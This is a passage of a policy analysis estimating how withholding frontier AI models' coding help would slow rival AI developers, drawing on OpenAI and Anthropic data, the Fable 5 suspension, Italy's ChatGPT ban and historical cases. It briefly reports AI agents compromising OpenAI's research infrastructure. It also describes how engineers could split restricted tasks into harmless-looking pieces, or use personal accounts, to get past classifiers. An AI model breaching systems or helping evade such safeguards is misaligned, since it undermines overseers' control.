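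An agent that runs for 5.7 workdays does not do the work of 5.7 researchers, because it may spend hours monitoring a training run or produce code that someone throws away. Spending can also rise because staff switch to more expensive models.

Token counts are a particularly poor measure of AI's influence on planning. A one-paragraph answer about which of two projects to drop uses almost no tokens but could redirect months of work. Researchers may also ask for such advice in an ordinary chat, which a count of coding-agent tokens would miss. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that those exploring new directions often asked AI to propose what to investigate. Planning's small share of tokens at OpenAI is therefore only weak evidence that AI has little influence on the company's direction.

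### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI updated its figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents succeeded without human help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

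Agents' success also depends on the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. They succeeded on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model and delivering its answers).

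These rates leave out work that agents finish with some help, though an agent that needs two corrections can still save most of a day. According to the September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks of the previous six months.

The change since March gives a rough idea of what falling back to an older model would cost. Suppose a task takes h hours by hand, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes c hours. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt is worthless, the average staff time is:

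time with an agent = c + (1 − p) × h

Using the agent saves time only if its success rate, p, is greater than c/h, the time spent briefing and checking it divided by the time the task takes by hand. At October's success rate of 35%, a six-hour task that needs one hour of briefing and checking takes 4.9 hours on average. At March's rate of 13%, it would take 6.2 hours, so the researcher would do better to work by hand. Going back to March's agents would therefore make the task take 22% longer. A three-hour task with half an hour of checking would take 33% longer, but the older agent would still be worth using. The checking times are invented, and the example leaves out failed attempts that a researcher could rescue, but it shows how a drop in reliability can make a useful model useless for long tasks.

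Easy checking matters for the same reason. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as in optimizing inference. They expect smaller gains in designing model architectures, where a researcher may need an expensive training run to find out whether an idea works. OpenAI's success rate of only 25% on inference and serving code may still be consistent with this. If an automatic test can reject bad attempts with almost no effort, c is close to zero and a 25% success rate still saves a good deal of time. Serving code also has to fit into a large running system, which is harder to test than the speed of one calculation.

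Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In an example from The Rundown AI, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired and tested it, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish this share, along with measurements of the oversight of agents and the division of compute.

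By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. The index weights each task by the time it would take a person, but it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Taken at face value, it suggests that if Anthropic went back to a six-month-old model, people would again have to lead about a quarter of its research work, with AI assisting them. Some of the rise probably comes from staff learning to delegate, a skill they would keep with an older model.

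OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. A team of 60 with agents would then be about as productive as a team of 100 without them. If the two sacrifices would slow progress equally, and progress follows the Cobb-Douglas function, then the exponent for labor is about 0.41 and losing the agents would slow algorithmic progress by about 19%. Most of the earlier estimates of this loss are larger. The question was hypothetical, though, and people who imagined keeping an older model would have offered less than people who imagined having no AI.

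### A rule for ranking tasks

The delay from losing a model on one task depends on three numbers:

delay = w × (p/q − 1) × b

Here w is the share of research effort the task takes while the model is available. Work on the task proceeds at speed p with the withheld model and speed q with the fallback, so p/q − 1 is the extra time the task takes after the switch, as a fraction of its original time. Finally, b measures how much a delay in the task holds up the rest of the project. It is 0 if the task has enough slack to absorb the delay, and 1 if each hour lost on the task sets the project back by an hour of effort. It can be well above 1 if a delay leaves other people or many chips idle.

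Suppose a task takes 20% of staff time and would take twice as long with the fallback. If half the extra time delays the project, the project takes 10% longer (0.2 × 1 × 0.5). This formula is an approximation for small changes, since managers would reassign staff after a large one.

OpenAI's token counts measure how much agents write, so they don't provide w, the share of the research that a task represents. Chan and colleagues recommend that outside organizations build time-tracking software to measure w. No research task has public data for all three numbers, so the ranking below is based on judgment.

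| Task | Share of effort | Help lost with a fallback | How far it holds up the rest | Rank today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research code | Largest | Moderate | Moderate | 1 |
| Debugging | Large | Moderate | Large | 2 |
| Training infrastructure | Moderate | Moderate | Very large | 3 |
| Chip-level code | Small | Large on unfamiliar chips, otherwise moderate | Large, up to a ceiling | 4 |
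| Running experiments | Moderate | Small | Large | 5 |
| Analysis of results | Moderate | Small to moderate | Moderate | 6 |
| Data preparation | Moderate | Small | Moderate | 7 |
| Choice of direction | Small | Small | Very large | 8 |

General research coding matters most because it takes up so much of researchers' time. The examples taken from Kwa assume that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and no other task takes nearly as much.

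Debugging comes next because a researcher with a broken experiment often can't continue the project until someone fixes it. OpenAI's staff say agents are especially good at troubleshooting internal research infrastructure, and the empty office hours support this claim.

Training infrastructure takes fewer people than general code, but mistakes in it are very expensive because a fault in the software that spreads a run over thousands of chips can stop all of them at once. Inference code matters for research as well as for serving customers. In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce many attempts at each problem before it can learn from them, so slow inference slows training.

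Running experiments ranks lower than its importance would suggest. A crash that nobody notices overnight can waste eight hours of a ten-day run, or about 3%. Current agents already monitor runs well, but an older model can probably catch many of the same failures. A complete ban would raise this task's rank, since people would have to watch the runs themselves. The largest runs may be an exception even when an older model is available. Chan and colleagues describe monitoring them as tricky work that relies on rules of thumb and quick interventions.

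AI already helps researchers draw charts and find patterns across runs. This work grows with the number of experiments, and in August OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a lot. If analysis falls behind, extra experiments are wasted, so this task could become more important.

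Data preparation ranks near the bottom because teams can do much of the cleaning and filtering alongside other work, and older models can help with it. Synthetic data, which models write to train other models, is an exception because a weaker model may write worse data, which then harms every model trained on it. A developer that used Claude's answers as synthetic data would also face Anthropic's separate safeguard against distillation.

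### Why the bottom of the list could become the top

Choosing a research direction comes last only because AI seems to contribute little to it so far. In interviews, OpenAI's staff complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about.

A small contribution could still matter a lot. Suppose one in five of the ideas that a laboratory tests at scale works, and advice from AI raises that to one in four. Without the advice, the laboratory would lose 20% of its successful ideas with the same staff and chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, the staff would have to work 1.5 times as fast to make up for the loss, a larger speedup than AI could plausibly provide by helping with charts or data cleaning.

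AI shows signs of starting to make this kind of contribution. OpenAI's interviewees said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to The Rundown AI, one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas. Chan and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. If such help becomes routine, a restriction that still allows it will leave researchers with the most valuable help a model provides.

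### Gains with a low ceiling

AI's help is easiest to measure on chip-level code, because anyone can time a kernel. Such code is also the clearest case of a limited gain, since a kernel already running at half of a chip's peak speed can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with algorithms that researchers have improved by orders of magnitude and may keep improving.

They expect this to produce "growth spurts" in AI progress, in which AI speeds up the parts of training it is good at, overall efficiency jumps, and the gains then fade as those parts approach their limits. Assuming a constant elasticity would hide this pattern, because the same research effort yields smaller gains near those limits.

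Optimizing kernels that run at a fraction u of peak speed can increase usable compute by a factor of at most 1/u. If u is 0.5, experiment compute could at most double, which would make algorithmic progress 1.37 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. Real kernels never reach the full factor because chips always lose some time moving data.

Kernels have much more room for improvement on a chip that has little software written for it. Suppose a developer's kernels get only 10% of such a chip's peak speed, and AI could help raise that to 50%. Usable compute would rise fivefold, and algorithmic progress would roughly double. The same restriction on kernel work could therefore slow one developer very little and another a great deal, depending on whose chips they use.

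This kind of shortfall can also be expressed as a lag. Suppose a developer's computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's does. If its kernels reach 40% of peak speed while its rivals' reach 50%, it has as much usable compute as its rivals had about ten weeks earlier. If its kernels reach only 10%, the lag is 16 months.

A low ceiling on improvement also makes it easier for a developer denied AI assistance to catch up. Once the leader's kernels run nearly as fast as the hardware allows, they can't get much faster, and the other developer's engineers can close the gap by hand. New chips reopen the gap, because someone has to write and tune kernels for each new design. No such limit is in sight for training methods, so losing AI help with those could slow a developer more in the long run, even if it slows them less this year.

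### What the Fable 5 restriction covers

Anthropic's current examples of restricted work are distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design, and kernels for certain non-standard chips. These fall in the middle of the ranking. The infrastructure and kernel work takes a small share of staff time but determines how much useful work a developer gets from its chips.

The wording on kernels is well chosen if the aim is to hold back developers with unusual hardware. Engineers have worked on kernels for standard chips for years, so those kernels have less room to improve, and refusing help with them would achieve less and affect more people. Anthropic leaves them out of its examples, which puts the emphasis on unusual hardware, where AI could make the largest difference.

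Accelerator design does not fit easily into Epoch AI's phases. A new chip takes a year or more to go from design to data center, so refusing to help design one today would not slow research for some time. Most AI developers also buy their chips from other companies and would never notice the refusal. For the few that design their own, a delay could eventually hold up every experiment they run.

The examples do not include general research code, analysis or choosing a research direction. The restriction covers some debugging, because the classifiers also check the files a model reads. A request for help with a crash in a distributed training system might trigger a classifier, but a bug in a plotting script probably would not.

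### Does ordinary coding help escape?

Much of the code in an AI laboratory looks like code anywhere else. A bank might also need a script that restarts failed jobs, a dashboard, or a program that reads files in batches. Even in restricted areas, an engineer can often split a job into pieces that look harmless on their own. For example, most of a distributed training system is networking, storage and error handling, which many other programs also need.

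Suppose general coding takes half of staff time and the restricted tasks take a tenth. In the running example, any task takes 42% longer with the fallback than with the strong model (2.83/2.0). If b is 1 for both, losing the strong model on the restricted tasks lengthens the work overall by 4%, and losing it on general coding lengthens it by 21%. The restricted tasks would have to delay five times as much work per lost hour to have the same effect as general coding.

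That could happen on days when a fault stops a whole cluster, or at a developer that is moving to unfamiliar chips. For a typical developer with standard hardware, most of the benefit of AI assistance probably comes from general coding, which a narrow rule would still allow.

Extra code is of limited use, however, because human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. If half of the extra code is waiting for a reviewer at any time, a slower coding model would in part only shorten the queue. In the calculation above, lowering b for general coding to 0.5 would reduce the effect of slower coding from 21% to about 10%, which is still more than twice the effect of losing the restricted tasks.

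### What a broad rule would cost everyone else

A company that withheld general coding help from AI developers would have to refuse requests that millions of other customers also make. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code alone accounts for 4.5% of all public commits on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, or about 2.6 million a week. Anthropic found in September 2025 that coding was a major use of Claude in its app and among business customers who build on its models. Withholding this help would also affect people who aren't programmers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that engineering or coding makes up more than a quarter of what staff in business roles do with Codex.

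Anthropic originally estimated that the narrow restriction would affect 0.03% of traffic. If coding made up 30% of traffic, a rule against all coding help would affect 1,000 times as many requests. Even if frontier developers made ten times as many ordinary coding requests as restricted ones, about 99 of every 100 refusals would go to other users.

A better classifier would not easily solve this. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of ordinary coding requests, those mistakes would affect 0.3% of all traffic, ten times the share Anthropic expected the whole narrow rule to affect. Narrowness seems to have helped with accuracy so far. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists frontier development, as of September, among the categories with the lowest false positive rates, along with biology and distillation. Anthropic also charges for requests in these categories that it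 refuses before the model answers, so a mistaken refusal wastes customers' money as well as their time.

Academic scientists would lose less than programmers from a rule against coding help. Liao and colleagues found that reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's messages about research, and the rule would not affect those. But a laboratory that depends on one piece of analysis software could lose much more than one would expect from its share of coding messages.

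A company could avoid most of this harm by refusing all coding help to known developers of frontier models, instead of refusing particular requests from all customers. This rule would cover the highest-ranked tasks, including those that no classifier can recognize. Engineers could still get around it with personal accounts or through another company's product. The restricted customers would also mostly be large laboratories with strong coding models of their own, and losing one supplier matters least to them.

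## What happened when access to AI models was cut

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have several times cut people off from models they were already using. Economists call such an episode a natural experiment. People lost access suddenly and for reasons unrelated to how well they were working, so a change in their output probably comes from the loss, even though they weren't chosen at random.

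### OpenAI's limits on its own researchers

The episode closest to the frontier happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service in which its training runs executed code, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that its unreleased Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI allowed researchers to run Astra only in higher-security environments.

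OpenAI reported in September that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2% in the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra's share of the computing power in these workloads fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only 2%.

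Research may have slowed by more than 2%. Researchers could have used those chips on other models before August 7 but chose Astra, so the replacement work was probably less valuable to them. The output of these workloads fell by about 9% if an hour of chip time was worth half as much on the replacement work as on Astra, and by 15% if the replacement work was worthless. However, most of the Astra computing between July 20 and August 6 was for testing safety and security improvements, so part of the drop may not have been in capabilities research.

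Some work also can't move to another model. A laboratory can only learn how its largest model responds to training by training that model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that many Astra workloads were waiting to move to the new environments. It describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring will also keep using computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers.

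The interruption was fairly short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concluded that Astra did meet the company's threshold for critical hacking ability and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI announced the model's release two days later, less than four weeks after the August restrictions. Calculating the delay would require knowing when OpenAI would have released Astra without the restrictions.

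The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the allocation figures as a measure of what a safety restriction achieves at a company that wanted it to work. The August restriction was meant to contain Astra, and a 59% drop suggests it did. It was much less effective at slowing research in general, because most of the chips were being used for other work within a week.

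All of this is only indirect evidence about withholding AI assistance. OpenAI's figures cover experiments on Astra, not researchers' use of Astra as an assistant. A developer that lost its AI assistants would keep its chips but have less labor to use them.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 became available, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to deny both models to foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. After government approval on June 26, some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

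*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites legal commentators who called this the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running model. Earlier controls applied to shipments of chips or transfers of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

People who lost Fable 5 still had good alternatives. The strongest remaining Claude model, Opus 4.8, scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. They could also use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it trailed Fable 5 on every major benchmark. OpenAI announced a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on June 26, but only about 20 customers had government approval to use it, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The general public could therefore use neither company's newest model in the last days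 of June.

Other models did just as well as Fable 5 on the task that prompted the order. Amazon researchers had reported that Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the test, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the result shows that models far apart on benchmarks can do equally well on a particular task.

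*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) studies what programmers lost during the suspension. It compares Fable 5 users with developers who never used the model over four periods: before the release, during the three days of access, during the suspension, and after Fable 5 came back. For each period, it measures the merge rate, the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that a project accepts. It assumes that without the suspension, the merge rate would have changed the same way in both groups.

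The study also tracks how many pull requests developers merged per week across eight upgrades within Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet families between February and September 2026. Its overall conclusion is the one in the title. This is evidence that a few points on a coding benchmark may matter little in everyday programming, and therefore that using a fallback model may reduce ordinary programmers' output only slightly.

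This is weaker evidence about research. The merge rate doesn't measure speed. Suppose a developer proposes ten changes a week with Fable 5 and six with Opus 4.8, and the project accepts half in both cases. The developer's output falls by 40%, but the merge rate stays the same. The rate is also a poor measure of quality if developers approve their own changes, which is why the study checked who had merged and approved a sample of 2,019 pull requests. Weekly counts do measure speed, but developers chose when to upgrade, so the study treats that result only as an association. Three days was also too little time for most people to reorganize their work around Fable 5 before losing it.

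The measured loss depends heavily on what researchers count. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers, finds that successive generations of AI coding tools have together raised commits (saved code changes) by 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%. If losing the tools reversed these gains, commits would fall by 64% and releases by 23%. A trained model is more like a release than a commit, so counting code would probably exaggerate how much an AI laboratory loses.

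Many people appear to have switched models instead of giving up AI. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, Anthropic's share of prompts rose to 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release and fell to 17.7% in the week of June 16. Total traffic still grew, from about 29 trillion to 32 trillion tokens a week. But some people may have switched because a strong new Chinese model, GLM-5.2, came out that same week.

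Knowing what Anthropic's own researchers lost would be much more informative, but the company's announcement refers only to "all users" and doesn't discuss its research staff. A 19-day gap is also too short to show up in METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, which is based on a limited number of models over many months.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to satisfy the government but which also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government still partly decides who gets access to the most capable models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the companies now need official approval for their lists of partners for restricted cybersecurity models, although the White House calls participation voluntary.

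### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy had a longer interruption, but with much older AI. The Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on March 31, 2023, and access returned four weeks later. Economists compared Italian programmers' public activity on GitHub with that of programmers in neighboring or similar countries.

The best-known result is also the least reliable. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after access was cut. That figure is the drop in the chance that a user published a software release on a given day, which was about 2.4% beforehand, and it covers only users who listed an organization on their profile. Broader measures of output showed no significant change, and the fall in releases had disappeared by the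 next three business days.

The same economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), and found no significant overall effect on output in the first four workdays. But Italians' daily chance of closing an issue (a bug report or other request) fell by 0.45 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.4%. Less experienced users became slightly more active without ChatGPT, perhaps because they no longer spent time on its mistakes.

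*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found that a combined count of new projects, commits and pull requests fell 6.4% over the whole four weeks.

| Study | GitHub users | Period without ChatGPT | All users | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Over 8,000 | First 2 workdays | Releases down by half, other output unchanged | No clear change | Releases down |
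| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Over 36,000 | First 4 workdays | No significant change in output, fewer issues closed | About 10% more likely to be active for 2 days | No significant change in output |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | 4 weeks | Output down 6.4% | Output down 15.2% | No significant change |

The two larger studies disagree about newer users, and the different lengths of the study periods don't fully explain why. Bonabi and colleagues found that output was 7.9% lower in the first week alone, which includes the four days when Kreitmeir and Raschky saw no overall loss. The studies used different control countries and defined experience differently. One treated half of all users as less experienced, while the other counted only the newest quarter as novices.

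Bonabi and colleagues estimate that output was down by 7.9%, 2.9%, 0.7% and 7.4% in successive weeks of the ban, with no steady trend. Only the first and last estimates were statistically distinguishable from zero. Average output was back to normal in the four weeks after the ban, though novices had not fully recovered. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, though this result is less certain. A longer ban might therefore have slowed learning as well as immediate work.

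Italians had few alternatives. Bonabi and colleagues say Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude had not officially launched in Italy, though Kreitmeir and Raschky describe both as accessible. GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, was still available. If many people had switched to it, the losses should have been clearly smaller in the programming languages it supported best. The losses were 5.2% in those languages and 8.5% in others, which the authors consider too similar to indicate much switching. Because some Italians evaded the block, both studies probably understate the effect of losing access completely.

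Frontier researchers resemble the experienced users, who lost little or nothing. But in 2023 ChatGPT answered questions and suggested code, whereas today's agents run experiments and work alone for hours. Italy's experience is therefore a poor guide to how much researchers would lose today. It is better evidence for how quickly people can recover, since it suggests they can return to their old pace within weeks of regaining access.

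### Outages

Service failures interrupt access far more often than governments do. ictbusiness.biz's *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports data from the network-testing company Ookla on days when a service received more than ten times its usual number of problem reports. Across four major AI apps, such days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

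Few researchers have used outages to measure lost work. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* studies 21 complete ChatGPT failures in 2023 and 2024, comparing small investors' trading in each five-minute interval with their trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. An AI company could apply the same method to its own records, counting the experiments its staff start and the bugs they fix during each outage. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* examines Reddit posts about an outage in December 2024, which show how users reacted but not how much work they did.

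In a South Korean study, ten office workers who used AI heavily went without it for four days and kept diaries. *Researchers Studied What Happens When You Take ChatGPT Away* reports that they got stuck on tasks they had been completing smoothly with AI. A short interruption can overstate how much a permanent ban would slow a laboratory, because people have no time to find new routines or relearn old ones. It can also understate the effect, because people can put off work that needs AI until access returns.

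### When one company cuts off another

Commercial cut-offs are closest to Anthropic's present policy, but there is almost no data on their effects. In June 2025, Anthropic ended most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy, with less than a week's notice. Windsurf still had some Claude capacity from other suppliers, let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts, and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. The sale to OpenAI fell through, and Windsurf regained direct access after Cognition bought it. No public study measured whether Windsurf's users wrote less software in the meantime.

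In August 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools in breach of its terms. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a week later, but the model must have been nearly finished by then, so its release doesn't show that losing Claude was harmless. Any effect would have appeared in later models, where outsiders can't separate it from everything else that changed. OpenAI also had its own coding models.

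These cut-offs enforced a rule that Anthropic already had. According to the Fable 5 system card, quoted by Willison, the terms of service forbid using Claude to develop competing models. Enforcing this through safeguards, according to the card, avoids speeding up "the actors most willing to violate these terms". The restriction therefore matters most for developers that would have broken the terms, since those that obeyed them had already given up Claude's help with this work.

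Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in some countries, including China. In September 2025, it extended this restriction to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by businesses from those countries. Chinese developers have kept producing strong models since then, including Kimi K2.7 and GLM-5.2, so the exclusion didn't stop them. It may still have slowed them, but nobody can observe how good those models would have been with unrestricted access to Claude, and US controls on advanced chips were also holding the same companies back.

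### How good is the next-best model?

The leading companies are so close that the one with the best public model often changes. Fable 5 was ahead of GPT-5.5 in June. By early September, Astra had scored 63% on the standard setup of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, well above any other public model (Fortune, 2026). By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on that setup and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, according to Mowshowitz. So a company that would have wanted its rival's model in June could have preferred its own in September.

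The tools around a model can matter more than these gaps. Fortune reports that Astra's September score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 63% to 99.9% when the test's organizers gave it more powerful tools. The test measures puzzle-solving, not research, but a developer left with a weaker model may be able to recover some of the loss by building better software around it.

The Rundown AI points out that laboratories can use a new model for research before outside researchers get it. OpenAI was running experiments on Astra by July 20, more than six weeks before it announced the release. Refusing to sell Fable 5 to OpenAI that summer would have denied it a model it was probably about to surpass.

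Researchers outside these companies depend on models they can buy or download. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to withhold because nobody can recall the copies. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the overall frontier by about three months on average. That estimate is now more than a year old, but the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind.

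Anthropic's code output can be used to estimate roughly how much a delay of a few months in access to AI tools would slow a developer. By Kwa's method, AI made the company's staff 1.6 times as fast in the last quarter of 2025, 2.4 times as fast in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.8 times as fast in the second. Greenblatt's formula implies that a developer whose tools were three months behind Anthropic's in mid-2026 would have made overall progress about 7% more slowly, or about 21% more slowly if its tools were six months behind. These estimates are probably too high, because some of Anthropic's gain came from staff learning to use AI well. But they also show that a lag of a fixed number of months slows progress more when models are improving quickly.

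### When joint withholding would be different

If one company withholds its model, the people it refuses can use its closest competitor's. Suppose the best model makes a startup's staff 2.8 times as fast, the competitor's model 2.6 times, and the best open-weight model 2.4 times. Losing only the best model would slow the startup's overall progress by about 4%. If both companies agreed to refuse the startup, it could still use the open-weight model, and its progress would slow by about 7%. A much larger slowdown would require the developers of open-weight models to join the agreement, and even then the models they had already released would remain available.

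An agreement among the leading laboratories not to sell to one another would change little for them, since each would still have its own best model. A joint rule would slow them substantially only if it also restricted their own researchers' use of AI. The changes at the top of the ARC-AGI-3 rankings suggest that a company that restricted only itself could quickly lose its lead. According to The Next Web, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has argued that no laboratory should keep scaling at maximum speed.

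Even a joint restriction could lose much of its effect within each company. OpenAI moved most of the chips it took from Astra to other models within a week, and its competitors could do the same under a shared rule that covered only their most capable systems. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover what happens to the computing power that new controls free up. Companies that agreed to withhold their best models from their own researchers would therefore also need to agree on how they could use the freed chips.

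## Earlier cases of denying scientists tools, knowledge or equipment

Most interruptions to AI access so far have lasted days or weeks, too short to show how going without an important input for years affects research. Longer cases predate modern AI. Economists have measured what scientists lost when war, contracts or patents kept them from other people's work, and what they gained when such restrictions ended.

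### Foreign science after 1914

When the First World War began, scientists in the Allied countries lost touch with colleagues in Germany, Austria-Hungary and the other Central Powers. After the war, Allied scientists organized a boycott that kept scientists from the Central Powers out of most international conferences for several years. The boycott officially ended in 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures how the separation affected research, using publications in 160 leading journals and worldwide lists of university professors.

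Harvard's librarians stamped each journal issue when it arrived, so the stamps show how long deliveries took. Before the First World War, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. American chemists could still read German research, but only after a long delay. Staff at an AI developer would be in a similar position if they could use only models that were a set number of months out of date.

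The share of citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations of research from home. Citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists didn't know about the new work, rather than that they refused to cite it.

Iaria and colleagues estimated the damage by comparing scientists in the same country whose fields had depended on foreign research to different degrees. Before the war, 32% of the frontier research that US biochemists cited came from enemy countries, mostly Germany, compared with 6% for US biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by 33% relative to the biologists'. The general pattern held when the economists accounted for war deaths and when they excluded chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons.

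Losing access to the best work did the most harm. Output fell about twice as much for scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of foreign papers as for those who had relied on the top 3%. The more productive half of scientists also lost 5 to 15 times as much output in absolute terms as the other half, partly because they had published more to begin with.

A top scientific paper contains a particular discovery that a slightly less important paper does not, but a second-best AI model can usually attempt the same tasks as the best one, with a lower rate of success. Falling back to the next best model may therefore harm research less than losing access to top papers. The result is a better guide to what a developer loses when it can't learn about a rival's methods than to what it loses when it can't use a rival's model.

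The losses also continued after access had largely recovered. By 1927, German journals reached Harvard almost as quickly as before the war, but scientists who had depended on enemy research had still not regained their relative output by 1930. Italian programmers, however, returned to normal within weeks of getting ChatGPT back, so losing access for many years may do lasting damage that a short loss doesn't.

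Denying knowledge to followers can eventually hurt the leaders too. The cut-off scientists wrote fewer papers worthy of a Nobel nomination and coined fewer scientific terms that later appeared in patents, and leaders could have built on that missing work. However, each side in the war lost access to the other's research, while an AI company that refuses to help its rivals keeps its own model. The study therefore shows how much isolation can hurt, but does not measure the loss to a leader that isolates only others.

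### Genes that belonged to Celera for two years

The private company Celera raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome. Celera published a draft in 2001 and stopped sequencing. It then controlled 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced, about 6% of all known human genes. The public project continued, and by 2003 it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft and made the data free.

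Its restrictions were fairly mild. Academics could use the data for free in non-commercial research if they agreed not to redistribute it, while anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a license. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the database to avoid waiting about two years for the same information, which they knew the public project would release.

*Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) compared Celera genes with others sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. About 3% of Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. Part of the gap arose because the public project had deliberately sequenced medically important genes early, so the genes left to Celera were less promising on average.

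Williams therefore also followed each gene before and after it became free, and compared Celera genes that the public project sequenced in 2002 with those sequenced in 2003. Earlier publications about a gene did not predict in which year the project would sequence it, so the comparison is close to an experiment. Together, the tests suggest that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

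The genes freed in 2003 soon attracted as many new papers each year as those freed in 2002, but scientists still knew less about how the 2003 genes affected health. The data were consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research for each additional year under Celera's terms.

An AI developer that regained access would probably make up more of its lost time than gene researchers did, because research effort in AI is growing so fast. Research on a gene jumped to a higher level once it was freed from restrictions, then stayed fairly steady. Without rapid growth in effort, the delay persists.

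Like the restriction on Fable 5, Celera's terms still allowed researchers most uses, but in Celera's case research fell anyway. Williams thinks the difficulty of negotiating licenses discouraged people. A company that had already paid to develop a test would have little bargaining power when it asked Celera for permission to sell the test. AI developers may likewise avoid work that a classifier sometimes blocks if they can't tell in advance whether they can finish it.

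### Mice and the variety of research

A count of papers can miss a change in the kinds of research people try. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) studied genetically engineered mice covered by patents that the chemical company DuPont owned or licensed. DuPont placed strict conditions on academic use and claimed rights over later discoveries. In the late 1990s it signed two agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that gave academics a free license, dropped those claims and made the mice available from a large non-profit supplier.

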